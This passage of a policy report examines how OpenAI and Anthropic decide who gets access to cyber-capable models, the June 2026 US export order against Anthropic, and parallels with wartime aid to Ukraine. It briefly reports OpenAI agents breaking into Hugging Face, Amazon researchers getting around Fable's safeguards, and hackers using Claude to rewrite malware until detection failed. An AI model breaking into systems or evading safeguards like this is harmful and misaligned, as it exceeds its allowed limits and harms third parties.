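OpenAI's best defence of its principle is that it checks applicants against a rule instead of inviting partners. A security researcher who has never met anyone at OpenAI can buy a key, prove her identity and apply. A company that picks partners individually is likely to favour organisations it already knows. CDAC, for example, depended on personal ties in Ukraine. OpenAI argued that automated checks would let it expand access based on evidence instead of "manual decisions".

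The numbers partly support this. By September, Daybreak had users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, while Anthropic had announced about 200 places in Project Glasswing. But OpenAI's figure combines Blue and Red, and Blue adds little for the most sensitive tasks.

The programme also still depends on human judgment. A computer can compare a face with a passport, but someone has to decide whether an applicant would strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, or how a computer should measure that. This criterion may favour a large security firm over a hospital that only wants to protect itself, much as Anthropic's did. OpenAI also set central rules for everyone, including that individuals could not apply for Red and that GPT-6 Cyber would need another approval.

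Identity checks are least useful for choosing between governments. OpenAI could easily verify that an email comes from Russia's foreign ministry, and would presumably still refuse the ministry access. Sanctions might require this in some cases, but they do not explain why OpenAI approved every verified American town in advance and announced European agencies individually. Baker gave a political reason when she described NATO's staff as "the people defending our democracies" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*). That is a defensible reason for helping NATO, but acting on it means deciding which governments get to defend themselves with OpenAI's best tools.

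A dishonest applicant may pass too, as happened with Ukraine's Starlink whitelist. An intelligence service could apply to OpenAI through a real person or a working company. OpenAI therefore also monitors use and requires legal promises from users.

Vetting users does not remove the danger that an AI agent will exceed its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", after its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to let an automated reviewer check risky actions before an agent carries them out, but did not require this.

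### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, strained the principle further. OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under internal rules that place "Critical" above "High", the level GPT-5.6-Cyber reached. In August, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra after tests pointed to critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

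When OpenAI released Astra, it kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, whom it seems to have chosen itself. Its later guides do not name the testers, explain how OpenAI picked them or mention any outside body involved in the decision. Everyone else got Astra with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's approach to its most dangerous model was similar to Anthropic's in April, except that ordinary customers could use Astra for other work.

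In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wide release with Anthropic's restrictive one. By the autumn, the two companies' access policies were much closer. Anthropic was accepting applications for Mythos from independent researchers, while OpenAI still reserved its specialised cyber models for organisations.

OpenAI has since relaxed the limits on Astra. By 21 November, every organisation with Red approval could use it with fewer refusals, and OpenAI was working on extending this to Blue. By 30 November, Blue users could also get fewer refusals if their organisation had Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue approval still gets the usual safeguards. Even Red access may be more restricted than what the first testers had, since OpenAI says some safeguards remain.

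OpenAI has placed new limits on its newer models. Only users with Red get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber is initially open only to the Red organisations that OpenAI approves for it. OpenAI appears to reserve each new model's riskiest functions for a smaller group and widen access later. This gives the smaller group a head start in finding flaws, while others have to wait for OpenAI to change the rules. For example, Ukraine was reportedly offered GPT-5.6 Sol almost three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra.

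## The US government's restrictions on access in June 2026

The Trump administration influenced OpenAI's choice of the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI introduced the model on 26 June 2026, it limited access to about 20 customers at the administration's request. Two weeks earlier, the administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had switched both off for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

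### The executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, President Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for vetting new AI models. Under his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

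Press reports, including an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), described the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the text of the order, the period comes earlier, before the developer gives the model to any other trusted partner. A developer that agreed to a review would have to delay even a programme like Project Glasswing until the review was over.

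Trump wrote that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licensing requirement. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had pulled an earlier version weeks before, when technology executives were at the White House for the signing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the review period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the system "voluntary in form", but noted that the administration had not previously engaged directly with pre-release testing of advanced models.

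The agencies had until 1 August to design the system, so it was not ready when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. But Anthropic had let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings on to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*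 (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running.

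Anthropic's summary slightly overstated the scope of the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Lutnick had required a licence for foreign access instead of prohibiting it, although the effect that night was the same. The legal definition of a foreign person also excludes lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so under the letter's terms a French engineer settled in Boston could have kept using the models. Some press accounts understated the effect. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in Euronews that the company had to cut off all non-US users, but Americans lost access as well.

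The more important disagreement was about what Amazon's researchers had found. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the method gave access to Fable's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had seen only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. On 30 June it added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It said every model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

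### How an export rule reached every user

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a rule. Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

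Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if the technology does not cross a border. The letter's restrictions could therefore apply to an Indian programmer visiting California as well as to a bank in Paris.

The order was very hard to obey selectively. SpaceX can geofence Starlink because it knows roughly where each terminal is, and Anthropic might have blocked foreign internet addresses in a similar way. But an address does not reveal a user's citizenship, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Since the order took effect immediately, the only sure way to comply was to stop serving everyone. Reddie allows that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to their government.

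The legal basis was weak. People who use Fable over the internet receive its answers, but not its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. Lutnick had also applied a provision about the intelligence services of particular countries to the whole world, including allies.

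The government's best reply would probably be that access can leak technology. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from that version to the source code.

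Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

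In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave a different reason, blaming the company's "recklessness" and unwillingness to address the problem. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and called the order a misunderstanding. Relations were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to national security after the company objected to some military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued.

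Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos gave officials some reason to worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from a similar model, so a report that someone had got around them deserved urgent attention. But the report justified an order only if the method gave access to the dangerous abilities, and most outside experts thought it did not.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis for this action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. His conclusion agrees with Anthropic's tests. Kessler defended the government's evaluation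 but did not describe its findings in the testimony that S&P Global reported.

Other critics objected to the procedure. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

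### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended more on a user's employer than on nationality. Chatham House noted that all the approved organisations were American. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. Fable, the version built for the public, had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed offline.

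OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the 20 or so customers, while OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether officials could veto a customer or only received the names.

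OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It called the arrangement a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable procedure, and released Sol more widely in July. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing who got new models "company by company", without a law or any oversight.

Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release but did not order it to. The request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, however, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. Companies are therefore considerably less free to decline to take part in the voluntary system than its text suggests.

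Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

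### Foreign partners and their governments

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given its first partners in April. Banks and technology firms in Project Glasswing kept using it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed that they still had access. Both are American, and it is unclear how many foreign members also kept theirs.

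Reports conflict on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had access when the order took effect. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access without notice. But the same outlet's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that ENISA had only an invitation, which Anthropic withdrew. The second account is probably correct, because it fits better with the European Commission's statements before and after the order.

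Some American companies also restricted their own foreign staff. JPMorgan Chase cut off employees in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

Allied governments had to deal with Washington instead of Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable. The European Commission opened talks with the White House and, according to Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026), said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

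According to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026), politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for Europe to depend less on American AI. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, the main European developer. At the G7 summit in mid-June, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expected this to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

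An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that US officials wanted to deal with a safety problem, not to cut Europe off, and that the order fell on foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This is plausible for the first letter, which left Americans without the models too. It is less convincing for the second, because by then officials could name the organisations they trusted and named only American ones.

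The government also continued to influence access after its order ended. From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on when international members of Glasswing could have the model.

### The rules in December 2026

No published American export rule now specifically controls foreign access to a commercial AI model running in an American data centre, though sanctions on countries such as Russia still apply. The government's main new rule of the autumn, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

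Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Biden administration introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Formally, AI models therefore face fewer export restrictions than they did before the June order.

BIS may nevertheless be more willing to regulate access than it was. It had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the November rule as a claim by BIS to authority over that service. The rule also controls the supply of chips and servers, which are physical goods, so it does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. BIS can still send another developer a private letter like the one in June.

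### How much choice a developer has

An American developer is much freer to refuse a foreign government than to help one. Neither the executive order nor the export rules oblige Anthropic to serve France or Japan, and it can serve them only as long as the US government does not object. An objection can take effect the same day. A court might eventually overturn it, but a foreign electricity company would lack the model in the meantime. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order within hours, although it disagreed with it.

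Refusing the US government is riskier for an AI developer than refusing other customers. Chatham House reports that on 5 June 2026 a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that wants to keep those contracts may have to accept uses it would refuse another customer.

A developer's freedom also depends on the model. The June order did not restrict Anthropic's older models, including Mythos Preview, so a foreign security team can probably rely more on a slightly outdated model than on the newest one. The American government helps review applications for the top tier of access to Mythos, so even in normal times Anthropic no longer decides alone who can use it for the most sensitive work.

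## How far the wartime cases are a precedent for AI access

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make the same four decisions as the companies that helped Ukraine: whom to serve, for which uses, at whose expense and for how long. The table compares their choices and shows who could overrule each company.

| Case | Whom | For which use | Who pays | When to stop | Who could overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
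| Microsoft's aid to Ukraine | Government, businesses and non-profits | Cloud storage and defence, but no cyberattacks | Microsoft | On announced dates, since extended | Ukraine over its own data, and the United States through sanctions |
| Google's Project Shield | Mostly news, human rights and election sites, plus some governments since 2022 | Keeping websites online | Google | No set date | The United States through sanctions |
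| SpaceX's Starlink in Ukraine | Civilians and the army, on listed terminals since February 2026 | Communication, with disputed limits on drones | SpaceX, donors and the Pentagon | No agreed date | For Starshield, the US government, according to Musk |
| CDAC | State bodies and infrastructure operators | Defence only | Member companies | When licences expire | Nobody in the group |
| Software companies leaving Russia | Customers in Russia, sometimes sparing schools and hospitals | Withdrawals ranged from new sales to installed products | The companies gave up sales | At once, or over nearly two years | The United States, which made some withdrawals compulsory in 2024 |
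| Anthropic's Mythos | About 50 chosen organisations, then about 150 more, and approved applicants since October | Defence, plus authorised attacks in the higher tiers | Anthropic at first, then users | At Anthropic's "sole discretion" | The US government, as in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Authorised testing, and for Ukraine only civilian infrastructure | Mostly users, but free for Ukraine | No published list of grounds | The US government, which asked for limits on GPT-5.6 Sol |

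Companies usually helped Ukraine first and set limits later, as SpaceX did when it restricted the use of Starlink to control drones a year into the war. The AI developers set conditions of use before giving anyone access, but have been only slightly clearer than SpaceX about when they would withdraw it.

The US government largely left companies to decide for themselves in 2022, but in 2026 it intervened about two months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The wartime cases therefore suggest that an AI developer has more freedom than it does. They are more useful as a guide to enforcing limits and choosing users, though the comparison is flawed in several ways.

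### A tool that can also attack

Unlike Project Shield, which cannot be used to attack, a model that finds flaws can help its user attack anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Russia-linked group had used its Claude models at almost every stage of attacks on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пов'язана з РФ хакерська група використовувала Claude для кібератак проти України*. The hackers built a system that kept rewriting their malware until security programs stopped blocking it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so the group presumably got around a countrywide ban.

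Starlink is a closer precedent for AI access than Project Shield, because the same terminal can connect a hospital or steer a bomb. SpaceX had only crude clues about how a terminal was being used, such as how fast it was moving. An AI developer can often read what a user asks the model to do, but a request to find flaws in a router looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or an intruder.

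Developers therefore also check who the user is, but an attacker can take over a trusted user's account. Компьютерное Обозрение's *OpenAI представила GPT-5.5-Cyber та фреймворк Trusted Access for Cyber* describes this as the main remaining risk in OpenAI's programme, even though OpenAI requires logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords).

A government with approved access may also want to use it to attack. Summaries of the Financial Times report about Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency disagree on whether the engineers were helping with attacks. Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, said there were about half a dozen of them and that it was unclear whether they or the model took part in hacking. SpaceX could at least say that it had never intended Starlink to be a weapon, but Anthropic knew that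 Mythos could write working attacks before it chose its first partners.

### Knowledge that outlasts access

Cutting off a badly chosen user achieves much less with an AI model than with a satellite service. When Starshield slowed down in October, Ukrainian pilots lost their drones' connections in mid-flight, but a user whose account Anthropic closes keeps every flaw and exploit the model has already found. An AI developer therefore has more reason than SpaceX to check users before giving them access.

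Honest users are less dependent for the same reason. A power company that loses access to Mythos keeps the repairs it has already made. It will need the model again when its software changes or attackers get better tools, but that may take months. A country can prepare for such a loss more easily than for a sudden satellite outage in battle.

### Who asked, and whom

Ukraine asked for help, and Fedorov published dozens of his requests to particular companies. Anthropic instead picked its first partners, and governments then tried to join them. Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said his ministry was quite nervous because nearly all the first members were American and none was Taiwanese. His officials stressed Taiwan's importance whenever they met their American counterparts, as 邱 reported in *趨勢科技納入Anthropic計畫 林宜敬：台灣資安防線不容有失*.

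South Korea's science ministry said it had been working continuously with Anthropic. On 3 June it announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body, had secured access to the Mythos model alongside the three companies in the Financial Times report (*South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*, The Straits Times).

States asked for help in 2026, but they had less influence over companies than Fedorov had. He could play dozens of suppliers against one another, while in April very few companies had a model like Mythos. He could also shame a company for holding back. Shaming Anthropic would have been harder, because it had refused wider access on the grounds that it was dangerous.

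### Choosing between friendly countries

After Russia invaded Ukraine, most Western companies had little doubt about which side to help. "If you had ordered a generic villain, you would have gotten Putin," one expert told Schroeder. In April 2026, Anthropic had no comparable basis for deciding whether to serve Belgium before Taiwan. The candidates for access were mostly friendly countries facing many of the same criminals and spies, so Anthropic could not rank them by sympathy for the victim.

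Anthropic's test was how much harm an attack could cause, which did not show which country was in most danger either. OpenAI had an easier choice when it offered Ukraine access in September, because Russia had already invaded. A war over Taiwan might make the choice clearer again, but defenders would benefit most from finding flaws before the war began.

### Repairs that cross borders

Microsoft mainly helped Ukraine when it moved the country's registers abroad, but a repair to common software protects everyone who installs it, including the enemies of those with early access to the AI. According to Point.md's *Anthropic планирует выпустить публичную версию модели Claude Mythos*, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that let attackers forge certificates and impersonate websites. The flaw has since been fixed for everyone. Russian network operators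 can likewise install the MikroTik patches that resulted from the Polish team's work with OpenAI's models.

Some early users also run services that other countries depend on. *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* (Goel) lists SWIFT, the international payments network, among the organisations that joined in June. A bank whose country has no access still benefits if SWIFT is harder to attack.

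Early access to a model therefore gives a country a head start on flaws in shared software. Other countries can benefit later, but they get no help with programs that only they use. Anthropic has also begun to offer open-source projects free regular scans, which should spread the benefits further, although finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. When Anthropic (2026) announced the scans on 8 October, it acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

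### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model finds a flaw in widely used router software on day 0, and the software's maker releases a patch on day 45. Two countries each have 1,000 routers that run the software.

- In Northland, an organisation with early access finds the flaw and warns the other operators. They all switch off the vulnerable feature by day 10 and leave it off until they have installed the patch.
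- In Southland, which has no access, operators learn of the flaw when the patch comes out. They install it at a steady rate over 90 days, so the average router waits 45 days and the last one is safe on day 135.

Suppose also that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch on the day it appears, and that they use any flaw as soon as they know about it. This assumption is harsh but plausible. *新興 AI 加速資安威脅 資安署三措施穩紮「資安基本功」* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that Taiwan's cyber security agency cites a tracker, Zero Day Clock, which put the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at 771 days in 2018 and 4 hours in 2024. The median presumably covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so many others may be less urgent.

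The table gives the average number of days for which a router in Southland is open to attack.

| Patch released | Time to install it everywhere | If attackers learn of the flaw from the patch | If attackers could find the flaw themselves by day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 90 days | 45 days | 70 days |
| Day 15 | 90 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Day 45 | 45 days | 22.5 days | 47.5 days |
| Day 15 | 45 days | 22.5 days | 22.5 days |

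The 70 days are the 25 days between the attackers' discovery and the patch, plus the average wait of 45 days. Northland's routers are safe in every row because their operators acted by day 10. If attackers had already known about the flaw on day 0, Northland would have been exposed for up to 10 days and Southland for an average of 90.

Releasing the patch 30 days sooner does not reduce Southland's exposure if attackers need the patch to find the flaw, because the exposure then begins and ends 30 days earlier. If attackers could have found the flaw themselves by day 20, the earlier patch cuts exposure by an average of 25 days. Installing patches twice as fast cuts it by 22.5 days in either case. A country without access therefore benefits most from other people's early patches when its attackers have good models of their own, but it can always reduce its exposure by installing patches faster.

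Northland's protection comes from the warning, and its other operators never needed to use the model. Some security companies offer a similar benefit across borders. TrendAI (2026), the business security arm of Trend Micro, joined OpenAI's programme in June. It says its "virtual patches", which block attempts to exploit a flaw without changing the software, can protect customers before the software's maker releases a patch. The claim comes from a press release, but virtual patches are a real way for customers in Southland to avoid waiting until day 45.

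More access to models will not necessarily get flaws patched sooner. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck as models find more flaws, and it advises organisations to assign more staff to check and fix them.

During the 45-day head start, anyone in Northland who knows about the flaw can also use it against Southland. A government with early access has to choose between reporting a flaw and exploiting it, and it may be tempted to exploit it. In 2017, Brad Smith wanted a treaty to settle that choice, but a developer's terms of use would restrain a spy agency much less than a treaty would.

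### Access for Ukraine and Taiwan

Ukraine has received privileged access to an AI model, but no public report shows that any developer gave the Ukrainian government a model before general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July and offered Ukraine a version with looser restrictions in September. OpenAI says Ukraine's digital ministry was using that version by November to protect civilian infrastructure. There is also no public report that Anthropic has given Ukraine's government access to Mythos.

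No public report shows that any developer has given Taiwan's government early access, or privileged access of the kind Ukraine received. A secret arrangement is possible, but Taiwanese officials have openly complained about being left out. In September Lin discussed AI and cybersecurity with officials and major technology companies in Washington, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's published rules have not excluded any country by name, so Taiwanese organisations can apply.

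Taiwan needs good defences. Focus Taiwan reported in *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) that overseas hackers used AI agents against its government agencies in July. According to the Financial Times, the hackers took over at least 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records, and then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. They reportedly built their tool from open-source agents, so restricting access to Mythos could not have stopped them. Researchers suspected a link to China because the hackers' messages were in simplified Chinese, but the ministry did not say where the attack came from.

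Taiwan has some indirect access through Trend Micro, which also joined Project Glasswing. The company is listed in Japan, but its founders came from Taiwan and most of its main research team is Taiwanese. Lin welcomed its membership as a gain for both countries. A commentary republished by 聯合新聞網, *南韓拿到關鍵AI授權…台灣卻不在名單上？*, objected that Trend Micro's access does not give its customers the same protection. Trend Micro can protect them from flaws in shared products, but it cannot search a ministry's own programs unless the ministry provides the code and the developer's terms allow it.

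The commentary attributed Taiwan's absence from the June list to its small market. South Korea is among the top five countries for use of Claude, and Anthropic has an office there. When a Taiwanese official asked Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann when the company would open an office in Taiwan, he said it would keep sending people from Japan. Business interest also partly explains who supported Ukraine. But market size cannot be the whole explanation for the June list, because it included New Zealand, which has a much smaller population than Taiwan. New Zealand, unlike Taiwan, belongs to the Five Eyes alliance.

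South Koreans had also worried about exclusion. In May, when only the United States, Canada, South Korea and Japan formally belonged to OpenAI's programme, 동아일보's *오픈AI 글로벌 보안 연합체에 한국 참여…“세계 4개국 뿐”* (2026) warned that hackers might concentrate on countries without access. This is plausible for the reasons in the worked example, but the July attack alone cannot confirm it, because Taiwan was a frequent target long before these models existed.

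### Who should decide

Leaving the choice to each company is fast, and the company knows its own model best. But the Tony Blair Institute warned in 2022 that technology companies intervened case by case, "sometimes dependent on one person's decision". Musk's refusal over Sevastopol a few months later was an example. Competition can correct bad choices, since a country turned down by Anthropic can try OpenAI, but only while several developers have comparable models. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink.

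The institute recommended that companies set up a "geo-technology board" to regulate themselves and avoid contradictory policies. If such a board chose who could use AI models, a country it refused would have no other supplier. Rivals that agree on whom not to serve may also break competition law. The board could avoid both problems by setting minimum security checks and sharing warnings about impostors, but each company would still choose its own users.

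Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" might eventually be the best host for large cybersecurity projects involving both companies and governments. Such a body could also rule on access, but developers could ignore its decisions unless they had signed contracts binding them to comply, and the US government could still overrule it. A harder problem is that a body every government trusts may find it difficult to refuse any of them access. ICANN, which depends on every country's acceptance, refused to act against Russia. But a body founded by democracies would have less authority elsewhere.

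Governments have the best claim to decide on wars and alliances, since voters can remove at least the democratic ones. But when Washington let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, all of them were American, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). A week earlier, Li's *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (2026) described G7 members as arguing over who could use the best models and whether a government could switch them off.

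Several governments deciding together might treat allies more fairly. The Tony Blair Institute proposed an alliance, based on the signatories of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, to secure its members' infrastructure and deal with technology companies. The alliance would give smaller members a voice, but it would not remove the US government's legal power over American developers. It might also be slow, as the Tallinn Mechanism has been.

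Published criteria would improve any of these arrangements, because whoever decides still needs a rule. OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said in Seoul in May that the company's goal was not to give advanced cyber capabilities to only a few (경향신문, *정부, ‘사이버 보안’ 오픈AI 손 잡았다···오픈AI “한국서 AI는 공공재”*).

Vague criteria, such as Google's "urgent circumstances", barely limit a company's discretion, but a hostile spy agency can learn from precise ones what to fake. A developer can publish who is eligible while keeping its methods for detecting fakes secret. Applicants it refuses can then use the published criteria to challenge the decision, provided the developer must give reasons and someone else can review them. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI describe no such appeal. An outside appeals panel would be easier to set up than an industry board or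 a new alliance, and it would have given Taiwan somewhere other than Washington to take its case.
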